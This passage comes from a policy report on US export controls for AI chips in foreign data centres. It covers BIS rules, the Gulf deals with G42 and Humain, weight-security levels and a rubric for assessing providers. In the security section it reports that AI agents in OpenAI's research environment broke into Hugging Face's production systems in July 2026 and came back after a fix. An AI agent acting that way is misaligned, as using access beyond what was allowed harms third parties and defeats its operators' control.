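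A court may take some time to settle this. The 2018 act exempts BIS's export-control work from much of the ordinary law on challenging agency rules, so the question may first reach a court when a company contests a penalty. Since 2024, American courts have also not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The rule's unusual origins at the Treasury and the National Security Council may explain some of what it leaves unclear. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

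An operator would be unwise to rely on these doubts. Even if it won in court years later, its suppliers could refuse to sell it chips in the meantime, and some already refuse to sell to anyone with Chinese customers.

### The Remote Access Security Act

BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* reports that the act would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to controlled equipment if the department found that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS would then have clear authority over the rental itself and would not have to treat it as a transfer of the chips.

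The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate has not acted on it. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The AI OVERWATCH Act may restrict remote access first. Eastland reports that the version approved for the annual defence bill includes provisions, backed by the Republican senator Dave McCormick, to stop Chinese AI firms from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised draft as a permanent ban on remote access to the most advanced chips. A ban would be much stricter than § 744.24, which lets a provider serve Chinese companies below the threshold and apply for a licence above it.

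Negotiators had not released the final defence package by 4 December. Until the text is public and the bill has passed, a provider signing a multi-year contract with a Chinese customer, even a small one, should include the right to end it if the law changes.

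## Checking physical and network security

Even a provider that has acceptable owners, accounts for every chip and refuses restricted customers can lose what it holds to a burglar, a dishonest employee or a foreign intelligence service. An assessor therefore also has to judge whether the provider is competent enough to stop them.

### What an intruder could take

Stealing chips means moving heavy machines, but stealing an AI model means copying a file of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's restrictions. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by RAND (2024), cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4. Running a stolen model of that kind would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

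A Chinese group that copied a leading model out of a data centre in Johor would gain much of what the chip controls are meant to deny it. It would still need chips to run the model, though far fewer than it would need to train one. An intruder who took control of the provider's systems could also use the chips directly, without appearing in the customer records.

Developers' know-how is valuable too. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. A data-centre operator usually sees less of this know-how than the developer's own staff, so the weights are the main concern here.

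How much security a site needs depends on what it stores. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so guarding a copy does little good. A regional operator that runs only these models has far less to lose than one that stores an American developer's unreleased model.

### What BIS has asked of data centres

BIS has twice published security requirements for foreign data centres. Neither set is still in force, but together they give a good idea of what American officials want.

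Applicants to the October 2024 validated end user programme had to describe their security, and BIS then set conditions to suit each one. As the Federal Register (2024) records, the application had to cover:

- physical and network protection at each site, such as round-the-clock monitoring;
- rules on which employees could enter the data centre or log in to its systems;
- plans for vetting staff, keeping logs and investigating incidents;
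- the way a cloud provider identified its tenants and controlled their access;
- measures to keep Chinese equipment and suppliers out;
- current and potential customers, unless the law prevented the applicant from naming them.

Approved companies had to let American officials conduct on-site reviews. Every six months they also had to report on their chips, their customers and how the customers were using the computing power. BIS expected only about ten applications, so it could judge each one individually.

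The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set fixed standards instead. The Code of Federal Regulations required either guards on patrol at all hours or perimeter sensors with a response within 15 minutes, and it banned windows in the server areas. The company had to be able to detect tampering and have a plan to prevent seizure of the chips. It also had to use vetted carriers, inspect each shipment on arrival, and report any theft or loss to BIS within 30 days.

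BIS also limited how fast data could leave any system that gave access to the weights of the most advanced models. Stricter terms applied if a connection was fast enough to extract the weights in six months or less. These terms permitted access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. Extracting a two-terabyte model in six months takes a connection of only about one megabit per second, much slower than home broadband, so almost any useful connection would have come under the stricter terms.

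The staff rules were based on people's work history. A Malaysian engineer who had once worked for Huawei, which is on the Entity List, could not have entered the data centre without an escort. One who had worked for ByteDance would have needed extra vetting. G42's ban on Chinese nationals would not apply to either of them.

Outside the eighteen allies, only sites owned or operated by a company from the United States or an allied country could store the most advanced model weights. A Microsoft-run site in Abu Dhabi could have qualified, but one that G42 both owned and ran could not, however good its security.

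According to BIS, companies had a year from publication, until January 2026, to meet the requirements in the rule's main security paragraphs. BIS abandoned the rule before then, so no provider had to show that it could comply.

### What FedRAMP High covers

The core of the 2025 standard was FedRAMP High, a level in the American government's cloud-security programme. FedRAMP has set its levels by how much harm a failure could do. Its *Understanding Baselines and Impact Levels* (2017) reserves High for systems whose failure could have a "severe or catastrophic" effect, such as those used in law enforcement, emergency services and health. Nearly 80 per cent of approved applications at that time were at the Moderate level, for systems whose failure could have a "serious" effect.

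The compliance company Agency counted 409 controls and enhancements at the FedRAMP High level in November 2026, against 322 at Moderate. The controls come from NIST 800-53, the American government's catalogue of security measures. BIS added nine more from the catalogue, including round-the-clock guards and a test in which specialists try to get into the building. An outside assessor that had already certified a cloud provider at the High level had to confirm compliance every year. BIS apparently did not require FedRAMP approval itself, so a Gulf firm with no American agencies as customers could have met the standard.

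According to Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls*, new FedRAMP rules that become mandatory on 1 January 2027 replace the Low, Moderate and High labels with Classes A to D. The High controls now belong to Class D. A contract that requires "FedRAMP High" should therefore also name the class and the edition of the rules.

A security approval covers a particular service within a stated boundary, so a hyperscaler's approval for its data centres in Virginia is weak evidence about the security of a hall it rents in Johor.

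### RAND's security levels

RAND's scale for protecting model weights starts from the attacker a system has to stop. Its researchers interviewed more than 30 experts, identified 38 ways to steal weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could use each one. They then set five security levels:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access controls and logs |
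| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Guarded data centres, weights kept only on servers, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Dedicated machines for weights, sweeps for unauthorised devices, attacks by an elite test team |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on data leaving, FedRAMP High, four independent layers of security |
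| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Each RAND security level includes everything below it, and FedRAMP High is only one item in SL4. A provider could therefore meet FedRAMP High and still fall short of SL3, for example by keeping weights on machines that other customers use. The 2025 rule required dedicated machines, and its limits on outgoing data resembled those in SL4. Overall, the rule probably came closest to SL3.

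SL3 is already demanding. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading AI developers were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3, with a few starting on SL4. An exporter who requires SL4 from an operator in Johor may be asking for more security than the model's developer has in its own offices.

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since drafted requirements that they hope developers can meet by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Their draft concentrates on features that take years to prepare, such as shielded rooms and secure entrances. A regional firm still designing its campus could include these more cheaply than a hyperscaler could rebuild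 a finished hall to add them. An assessor should ask about them before construction starts.

RAND's security levels mostly assume a foreign attacker, and its researchers warn that model weights are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services use state power against organisations on their own soil. A hyperscaler with a data centre in such a country faces the same intelligence services as a regional firm there. Guards at either company's site can stop a burglar, but they are unlikely to stop the host government's soldiers.

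### Certificates, audits and simulated attacks

Providers commonly advertise SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. A SOC 2 report is an accountant's assessment of a service company's controls, and ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Both show that an outsider has examined the provider's procedures, but a logo on a website doesn't show which buildings the outsider checked or what problems they found.

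An assessor should ask for the full SOC 2 Type 2 report, which describes the audit's scope and lists the exceptions. Type 2 covers how the controls worked over several months, while Type 1 covers their design on a single date. The assessor should also check that the report includes the site where the chips will go.

An auditor mostly checks whether the company follows its procedures. A test team tries to get in by any route the client allows, so it can find mistakes that the procedures don't cover. The test covers only the systems and period set in the contract. The assessor should find out who set those limits, whether the test included the building and the staff, and when the provider fixed what the team found.

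### The hyperscalers' security record

The large American cloud providers have passed more outside scrutiny than anyone else in this market. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all run services approved at FedRAMP's High level. But Microsoft suffered one of the most serious intrusions of recent years.

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, whose department writes the chip controls. According to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and private experts, the hackers had a signing key, which Microsoft's systems use to prove that a login is genuine. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but postponed this. A second flaw let the hackers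 use the key to get into almost any Exchange Online account in the world.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, using a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium service. Nine months later, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key. It also took about four months to correct a mistaken public explanation after admitting the mistake to the board.

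The Cyber Safety Review Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It also found that other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked, so an assessor shouldn't treat the hyperscalers as equally secure. The board recommended special reviews of FedRAMP-approved services after serious incidents. One member, Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, wrote that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to improve (Joyce 2024, *Cyber Safety Review Board*).

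A more recent failure involved OpenAI, which isn't a hyperscaler but is on the Emirates list of trusted American companies. In July 2026 AI agents in OpenAI's research environment broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to the timeline in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), OpenAI found agents misusing an internal server on 4 July and fixed the problem, but the agents were back by 8 July. Hugging Face detected the attack on 13 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents six days later. A data centre therefore also has to limit what its customers' software can do, even when the customer is reputable.

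### Tests of neoclouds

Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis tested 25 providers between April and July 2026, using ordinary customer access. They exploited publicly known weaknesses, some of which had been public for more than three years. At some providers they could see information about other customers or read their data. At one they ran their own code inside a second customer account, which they also controlled. The exposed customers included banks, universities, AI developers and the national intelligence agency of one of the world's ten largest economies.

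The article does not give the number of companies, out of the 25, that had each fault, or name most of the affected companies, so it does not show whether a particular neocloud is safe. The sample consisted of companies willing to lend their machines, and SemiAnalysis sells research to the industry. The tests covered separation between customers but not guards or staff vetting. Still, the results come from actual attempts, and every provider either confirmed that it had fixed the faults or let the testers check.

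Large clouds also had gaps. In one comparison, Microsoft's Azure passed all four version checks and an unnamed smaller provider failed all four, but in another environment Azure's GPU driver was older than the recommended minimum.

The providers' reactions to the findings are also informative. Some were slow to answer or confrontational, and one company's marketing team twice asked the testers to remove or reword a finding. Microsoft and Google pay researchers six-figure sums for the most serious flaws, while Together was the only neocloud the testers knew of that paid at all. A provider without a budget for rewards can still publish an address for reports and answer them promptly.

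SemiAnalysis also rates providers, and its *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works* lists security as one of ten criteria, along with others such as price and reliability. A provider can land in the "Underperforming" tier for lacking SOC 2 or ISO 27001, but also for offering only old chips, so an assessor has to read the security comments behind the grade. CoreWeave's *Building for What’s Next* announces the company's top grade and claims compliance with both standards. An assessor can use that claim as a starting point for requesting the reports.

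### What is public about G42 and Humain

Neither G42 nor Humain has a grade in the November 2025 ratings. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* lists Core42 and Humain's computing service among 26 "Unavailable" providers, which SemiAnalysis could not test for reasons such as serving only governments or not having launched yet. The label isn't a bad mark, and it also applies to Megaspeed and Indosat. SemiAnalysis has since published a third edition, so an assessor should check for a newer result.

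G42's public statements about its controls, including the ban on Chinese nationals and the terms that came with Microsoft's investment, don't show how the controls perform under attack. An honest company may have good reasons to keep details of its defences private.

The assessor should ask both firms for the latest audit and test reports on the building that will receive the chips, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. The staff-vetting policy and a list of past incidents would also help. If a partner such as Microsoft operates the machines, the assessor needs the same documents from the partner, because the building's owner may control physical access while the partner controls the network.

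### Reading a clean record

A young provider's claim that it has never had a breach is weak evidence of good security, even if the claim is honest. According to RAND, most advanced intruders remain undiscovered for years, and national security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of the best-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Suppose a secure provider has a 10 per cent chance of a serious intrusion each year and an insecure one has a 50 per cent chance. Suppose also that one intrusion in five becomes public. If the assessor starts with no idea which kind of provider this is, a clean public record changes the odds as follows:

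| Public record | Chance if secure | Chance if insecure | Probability that the provider is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clean year | 98% | 90% | 52% |
| Ten clean years | 82% | 35% | 70% |

These rates are guesses, but with any similar rates, one clean year would barely change the assessor's opinion. Ten clean years would count for more, though a provider with poor logs could have a clean record because it never noticed an intruder. The State Department caught the hackers in Microsoft's system because it had the right log and somebody followed up on the alert.

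An assessor can therefore learn more from the provider's small incidents, such as a stolen password or a visitor in the wrong corridor, and from how long staff took to notice them. A young firm can also hire a capable outside team to try to break into its network and building, then give the assessor the full report and the dates when it fixed each problem.

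## Choosing an arrangement and setting its conditions

An assessor seldom has to choose between a hyperscaler and a regional firm for a whole project. Most large projects in the Gulf split the work between the two. Microsoft, for example, owns part of G42, and G42's data-centre company, Khazna, has been building data halls for Microsoft. The assessor therefore has to decide which company should own the chips, which should run them and choose the customers, and what the exporter or BIS should demand from each.

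### A hyperscaler's own site

Microsoft (2025) put its spending in the Emirates at $15.2 billion between 2023 and the end of 2029, including its $1.5 billion investment in G42. Licences from the Biden administration let it install chips equivalent to 21,500 Nvidia A100s, a model from 2020. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved newer GB300 chips equivalent to another 60,400 A100s. If Microsoft measured equivalence by TPP, the two amounts together equal about 26,000 H100s.

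Microsoft owns and runs these chips and signs up the customers, so it can act from the United States to cut off a customer in minutes. It has less control over the buildings. Where it rents from Khazna or another local firm, the landlord can cut the power or lock the doors, and the Emirati government can do the same at any site in the country.

War can also take a site out of its owner's control. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026) reports that in September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of its Emirati zones. Chips are also easy to lose in a damaged hall, so the contract should require a new count by serial number after any attack, before salvage crews clear the building.

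### A hyperscaler as a regional firm's tenant

Humain plans to buy chips and let an American company use most of them. In October 2026 it expanded its order with Nvidia to as much as 84 megawatts, or roughly 27,000 chips. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) reports that about 6,000 B300s should arrive in the last quarter of 2026 for Humain's own cloud, followed from mid-2027 by about 21,000 Vera Rubin chips drawing 70 megawatts. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 megawatts, which would be about 15,000 chips, are for an American customer that Humain has not named. The plan still depends on final agreements.

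Humain's staff could open the servers or switch them off. The tenant would choose who uses its block, and if it installs its own software, Humain would see little beyond power use and hardware faults. If the tenant is Amazon or Microsoft, its customer checks are a safeguard, but only for those 50 megawatts. A young American neocloud might add very little protection. BIS therefore needs to know who the tenant is before it licenses the chips, even if the public does not.

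A tenancy can have more layers than this. Nebius, an AI cloud company based in Amsterdam, has signed a preliminary agreement to take up to 50 megawatts from late 2027 at a campus that Humain is helping to develop in Oxagon, on the Red Sea. A Saudi infrastructure firm, DataVolt, will own and operate the site, and Nebius will have its own customers. The capacity is given as power, so an assessor would have to find out separately who will own the chips. If Nebius brings them, Humain may be little more than a developer. If Humain supplies them, both companies need full checks.

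The same hyperscaler can also have two roles in one country. In *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*, Combs (2026) reports that Amazon's own Saudi cloud region should open by the end of 2026 and that Amazon also has a partnership with Humain. Evidence about Amazon's own region would be a poor guide to the partnership.

### The Gulf deals of May 2025 and the licences that followed

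President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025 produced the plan to let the Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Reuters reported at the time that the preliminary terms gave 100,000 of these to G42 and the rest to American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. In return, the Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

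The first licences for G42 and Humain came on 19 November 2025. The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised each firm to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, which for G42 was about a third of one year's share under the May plan. If each GB300 counts as one B300 chip, 35,000 have an aggregate TPP of 1.89 billion, equivalent to about 119,000 H100s. Each regional firm therefore got permission to buy more than four times the computing power Microsoft had reported for its own sites in the Emirates. Officials did not allocate chips according to how reliable they thought the hyperscalers were.

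The approvals were conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Commerce did not publish these requirements but said BIS was "engaging with the companies" about them, which suggests some details were still open. Hawkins reported in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* that people familiar with the approvals would not describe the security conditions either. G42 (2025) said its own compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, would govern the chips and had approval under Commerce and BIS guidelines.

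An outsider cannot learn from any of this how often BIS may visit, how much capacity the firms may rent to foreign customers, or what happens after a breach. In a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, Mohammed Soliman called on Commerce to publish the requirements so that chipmakers and operators could plan around them. Another regional firm could use a published reporting timetable or list of grounds for withdrawal to prepare an application, and neither would help anyone break into a site. There is a fair case for keeping the details of a site's defences secret.

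G42 announced in February 2026 that it intended to build a stronger system for overseeing its chips. Jacob Helberg, an under-secretary of state, told a House committee that the system would use cryptographic tracking and checks on end users, and would give American policymakers "total transparency". *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) describes the plan as voluntary and still an intention. The first batch of chips had reached the Emirates by 8 May, according to *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official* (Khaleej Times, 2026). An assessor should ask G42 whether the tracking was working by then and which American office can see the results.

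The July 2026 rule then let G42 and Core42 import chips without a licence until April 2027. The Federal Register text sets no quantity and no split between Emirati and American companies, so the one-fifth share does not appear in the export rules. BIS also left the address column for both firms "reserved", so the approval is not tied to any inspected building.

Humain has received nothing comparable. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that Saudi Arabia's permission "may be ephemeral" because officials can revoke a licence, whereas the Emirates now have a standing status. This seems to overstate the difference for G42 itself, because its status lasts nine months unless BIS extends it, while BIS licences normally run for four years.

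Humain's problem is more likely to be the size of its order. A Vera Rubin chip has a TPP of about 140,000, based on the peak speed listed in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. The 27,000 chips in Humain's expanded order would total nearly 3.3 billion TPP, about 1.7 times what Commerce authorised in November 2025. Unless BIS has since approved more, Humain will have to apply again before the 2027 deliveries, and officials could then review how it has handled the first 6,000 chips.

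### Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster with a reported cost of $30 billion, is the first phase of the five-gigawatt campus near Abu Dhabi. The partners announced in May 2025 that G42 would build it and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank are also involved.

The first 200 megawatts should come online this year. In August, a Khazna executive told Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) that workers had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and were installing equipment. In October, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reported that progress on this phase was unclear and that all later phases were still only planned. Soliman's memo estimates 500,000 chips per gigawatt, so the first 200 megawatts would need about 100,000. G42's November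 licence would have covered about a third of them. At the import rate agreed in 2025, supplying all five gigawatts would take five years.

A shared campus makes it harder to say whose chips they are. A cluster that G42 pays for and OpenAI uses could count towards either the Emirati or the American share. This also affects the April deadline, because the Emirates exemption depends only on the ultimate consignee and the end users. If G42 takes delivery and its approval lapses, those shipments will need a licence even though OpenAI and Oracle are still on the list. If Oracle takes delivery, and it and OpenAI are the only end users, the lapse may change nothing, and G42 could probably still pay for the chips. BIS should decide before April how it will treat such arrangements, since the partners could otherwise avoid the deadline by changing the consignee named on the shipping documents.

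The war has complicated the plan further. Six people told Reuters that the Emirates were revising it, and four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead of a single campus. Officials were considering air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 said that work on the campus was progressing as planned. Spreading the chips across more sites may protect them from missiles, but inspectors would have more buildings to visit.

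The table shows who would probably hold each kind of control in the four cases. Some contracts are private, so an assessor should confirm the entries.

| Arrangement | Owns the chips | Runs them | Knows the users | Can switch them off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's sites in the Emirates | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft remotely; the landlord and the government on site |
| Humain's block for an American tenant | Humain | Humain the hardware, the tenant the software | The tenant | Humain on site; the tenant can stop its own use |
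| Humain's own cloud | Humain | Humain | Humain | Humain and the Saudi government |
| Stargate UAE | Not announced | OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI and Oracle | The operators remotely; G42 and the government on site |

The last column does not list the US government. It can order an American operator to stop serving a customer, but it would need help from Humain or the Saudi government to cut off a customer of Humain's own cloud.

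### Making conditions last after delivery

An exporter has the most leverage before the chips ship, and staged delivery prolongs that leverage. Suppose BIS licensed 35,000 chips in five batches of 7,000 and released each new batch only after a count of the chips already delivered and a check of customer files found no problems. A provider caught cheating after the first batch would lose the remaining 28,000 chips. After the fourth it would lose only 7,000, and after the fifth it would lose nothing unless it wanted to buy more.

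Most providers will want to buy again, because a Vera Rubin chip has about 2.6 times the TPP of a B300. The conditions should therefore say that a breach also counts against future orders. Staging delays some deliveries, and Soliman points out that delay reduces the return on chips because they spend only a short time at the top of the market. BIS could limit this loss by committing to decide within, say, 30 days of each count.

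**Host governments.** A host government can do what BIS can't, such as search a data centre or stop a container at the port, but its promises are hard to enforce because no court will hear the case. Microsoft describes the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement that accompanied its investment in G42 as, despite its name, a binding framework "between two private companies", drafted in consultation with the US and UAE governments. It covers physical security, export controls and customer checks. If G42 broke it, the right to sue would normally belong to Microsoft, which is a G42 shareholder.

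Washington may also hesitate to punish a government it needs. The Emirates gained wider access to chips after carrying out dozens of airstrikes against Iran and intercepting hundreds of missiles, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips*. The Stargate site is close to Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Critics see another reason for leniency because G42's chair, Sheikh Tahnoon, was among those behind the $500 million purchase of 49 per cent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The White House denies any conflict of interest. Democrats promised to investigate if they won Congress, and they won the midterm elections in November.

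Reporting duties cost little and continue to work after installation if they bind the company holding the chips. A false report to BIS can itself be an offence, and is often easier to prove than a diversion. The November 2025 conditions presumably still apply to chips G42 received under that licence, but the July rule does not extend them to chips that arrive without one. Unless G42 has accepted the same duties in a separate agreement, chips in the same hall could be under different rules.

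Inspection rights depend on the host letting the inspector in. BIS's officer in the Emirates works with the local authorities, but Park told EnterpriseAM that it was unclear whether Humain had a similar arrangement. A government would have an understandable reason to turn foreign inspectors away from a site that holds military data. The licence can therefore bar the licensed chips from any hall that holds such data, and automatically stop the next batch if anyone refuses a visit.

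When an export approval expires, new deliveries stop but the installed chips keep running. The expiry date also works only if the government is willing to let the approval lapse. Park expects Abu Dhabi to keep its status without restructuring G42, and thinks the "gray area" will last as long as the United States sees commercial interest and no evidence of risk. If BIS extends the approval in April and G42 has changed nothing, other firms will reasonably conclude that such deadlines are negotiable. An expiry date on the use of the chips would be stronger. The supplier or an American partner could keep ownership and lease the chips to the provider, which would have to return them when the lease ended. Even then, removing them would depend on the host country's cooperation.

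Withdrawal has even less effect on machines already in place. BIS can revoke a licence or put a company on the Entity List, which would cut off new chips and many spare parts, and software suppliers can stop updates. But a well-run cluster could work for years without any of these. American operators could act faster, since OpenAI and Oracle could remove their models and software from Stargate UAE and lock users out, though the hardware would still be there.

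Assets in America may therefore be the best protection against a regional firm, and G42's are growing. Core42 raised $550 million from HSBC in June 2026 and is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts. It has also leased 20 megawatts in Minneapolis. A court could act against those assets, although HSBC may have first claim on some. For a firm with no American assets, an exporter could ask for a bank guarantee that pays out if the firm refuses an inspection or cannot account for its chips.

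### What host countries lose by relying on hyperscalers

If BIS or an exporter insists on a hyperscaler, the host country gets computing power that a foreign company controls under foreign law. Jesse Marks, who runs the advisory firm Rihla, told EnterpriseAM that whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs inside it. A ministry that keeps tax or health records in an American cloud is also exposed to American court orders. The company can encrypt the data and let the ministry hold the keys, which removes much of the risk that the company will see the data, but the company can still end the service.

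A state that runs its own data centre has a different weakness. Marks notes that Amazon could shift work to other countries after the attacks, while a government with one site of its own might have nowhere to move its work. Estonia solved this by keeping copies of its core databases in a Luxembourg data centre that Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian permission. No Gulf state has such a site yet. Security and independence can therefore conflict for the host too, so a government could sensibly place some of its work with a hyperscaler and run the rest itself.

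Critics also fear that a country whose firms only resell Microsoft's services may never learn to run large clusters. Microsoft answers that it has almost 1,000 staff in the Emirates and works with 1,400 partner firms employing nearly 45,000 people. But local operating costs and the cost of goods sold make up only about $3.6 billion of its $15.2 billion, or roughly a quarter. Construction adds to the local share, but much of the remaining capital presumably goes on American chips. It is also unclear how many of the partner firms' jobs depend on Microsoft.

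Soliman thinks the conflict is exaggerated. He told EnterpriseAM that the Gulf gains autonomy by becoming part of America's computing network, and that sovereignty is a matter of degree. His argument is plausible for the Emirates, which have money, energy and military value to Washington. Indonesia or Brazil would have much less to bargain with.

### Whether buyers would turn to Huawei

The argument American officials hear most often is that a country will buy from China if it is refused Nvidia chips or offered them only through American clouds. Microsoft and Nvidia made this argument when they lobbied against the Biden administration's rules.

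Malaysia provides the best recent evidence for it. In September 2026, people familiar with the plans said the government was leaning towards Huawei's Ascend 910C chips for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million). According to The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*, this would be the first known case of a foreign government officially choosing Chinese AI chips over American ones. Huawei is also competing to build a data centre for the Egyptian government.

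But in September most Malaysian buyers could still get American chips without a licence, because BIS did not impose the five-country requirement until November. Officials may have seen the controls coming, but a refusal by Washington cannot have been the main cause. The project's stated aim was control over national data. The case therefore supports the critics' worry about dependence more than the claim that export licences drive countries to China.

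Huawei's own statements give some support to the view that the risk is overstated. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, said in September that the company could not satisfy demand in China and had no plan to expand "in a fully-fledged way" abroad. It supplies limited volumes to a few countries. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports a production target of about 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips for 2026 and forecasts that this will fall short of demand. One DeepSeek data centre in Inner Mongolia is due to take at least 160,000 chips of a related model, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*.

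Huawei's chips are also slower, which makes the shortage worse. The 950PR peaks at 1 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, against 10 quadrillion for Nvidia's B300. At that ratio, matching the 35,000 chips that Commerce authorised for Humain would take about 350,000 of Huawei's, nearly half its target for the year. Real workloads also depend on memory and networking, so the true ratio could differ, but Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the Gulf in 2026. A buyer would also run a legal risk, because American officials warned in 2025 that using the Ascend 910C could violate US export rules. The Emirati ambassador in Washington said in May 2026 that his country was "not hedging".

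The shortage may not last. SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes the chips, aims to increase its most advanced production fivefold within two years, and Huawei plans a faster chip for 2028. Smaller buyers may not have to wait, since Huawei can supply a project of Malaysia's size now if it decides the prestige justifies diverting chips from Chinese customers. Chinese companies can also sell cloud services abroad without exporting many chips, and Huawei's cloud business has operated in Saudi Arabia since 2023.

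The threat of a switch to Huawei is therefore a poor reason to relax conditions on a Gulf campus, but a better reason to consider a small government project on its merits. A Malaysian operator with a few hundred American chips, running public services under Malaysian law and open to inspection, would answer most of the sovereignty objection. If the chips went missing, the loss would be small compared with the number already licensed to the Gulf.

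## A worked comparison of two applicants

Suppose two companies each want 20,000 Nvidia B200 chips for a data centre in Malaysia. Each order needs about 30 megawatts at the 1,500 watts per chip assumed earlier. Company A is the local subsidiary of an American hyperscaler, and some of its cloud customers are headquartered in China. Company B is a three-year-old AI firm in Kuala Lumpur with twelve customers, none of them Chinese, and it has offered to let inspectors see everything. A fund whose owners are hard to trace holds 18 per cent of Company B.

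### The rubric

An assessor can use the same rubric for both companies, based on the four checks already described: ownership, custody of the chips, customers and security. Some findings should end the assessment until the applicant puts them right:

- The provider will not identify its customers, even in confidence.
- Nobody can establish who the provider's parent is, or who else can direct it.
- The provider blocks a count of its chips or cannot explain missing ones.
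- The provider has knowingly supplied a false document.

According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the law already treats the first of these almost as severely. An unexplained parent company is just as serious because it might be Chinese, and Katten notes that BIS still presumes denial for most sales to companies headquartered in China. Good security and careful record-keeping would not change that presumption.

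The other findings differ mainly in how well they have been checked. A claim is *stated* if the applicant only asserts it, *documented* if the applicant supplies records that an outsider could test, and *audited* once a competent outsider has tested them. It is *continuously verified* if new evidence keeps arriving without anyone requesting it.

| Check | Stated | Documented | Audited | Continuously verified |
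|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A chart from the company | Register extracts, shareholders' agreement, loan terms | An accountant traces who paid for the shares and who gets the dividends | The company must report changes before they take effect |
| Custody | A promise that all chips are on site | An inventory by serial number | An outsider checks machines against the exporter's list | Location software, plus visits at short notice |
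| Customers | A written policy | A list of customers, their owners and their chips | An outsider picks files from the billing records | A running total for restricted customers that the supplier can see |
| Security | A certificate on a website | A full audit report covering the building | A test team tries to get in | Outside monitoring, with dated repairs |

BIS already asks for documented evidence about customers when exporters sell H200 chips to China or Macau. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the exporter must describe the buyer's customer checks and list any remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. This gives BIS names to investigate, though nobody may have checked them yet.

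Larger orders should require stronger evidence. Documented evidence on all four checks is probably enough for up to 2,000 chips, while orders of up to 10,000 should have audited evidence. Above that, custody and customers should be continuously verified, because a provider can move servers or sign up a tenant much faster than it can change its shareholders. An assessor could reasonably choose other cut-offs. The weakest grade should decide the result, because an average would let excellent security make up for an unknown owner.

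### Brand, size and nationality

The table has no rows for brand, size or nationality because each matters only if it lets the assessor verify something or lets someone punish the provider.

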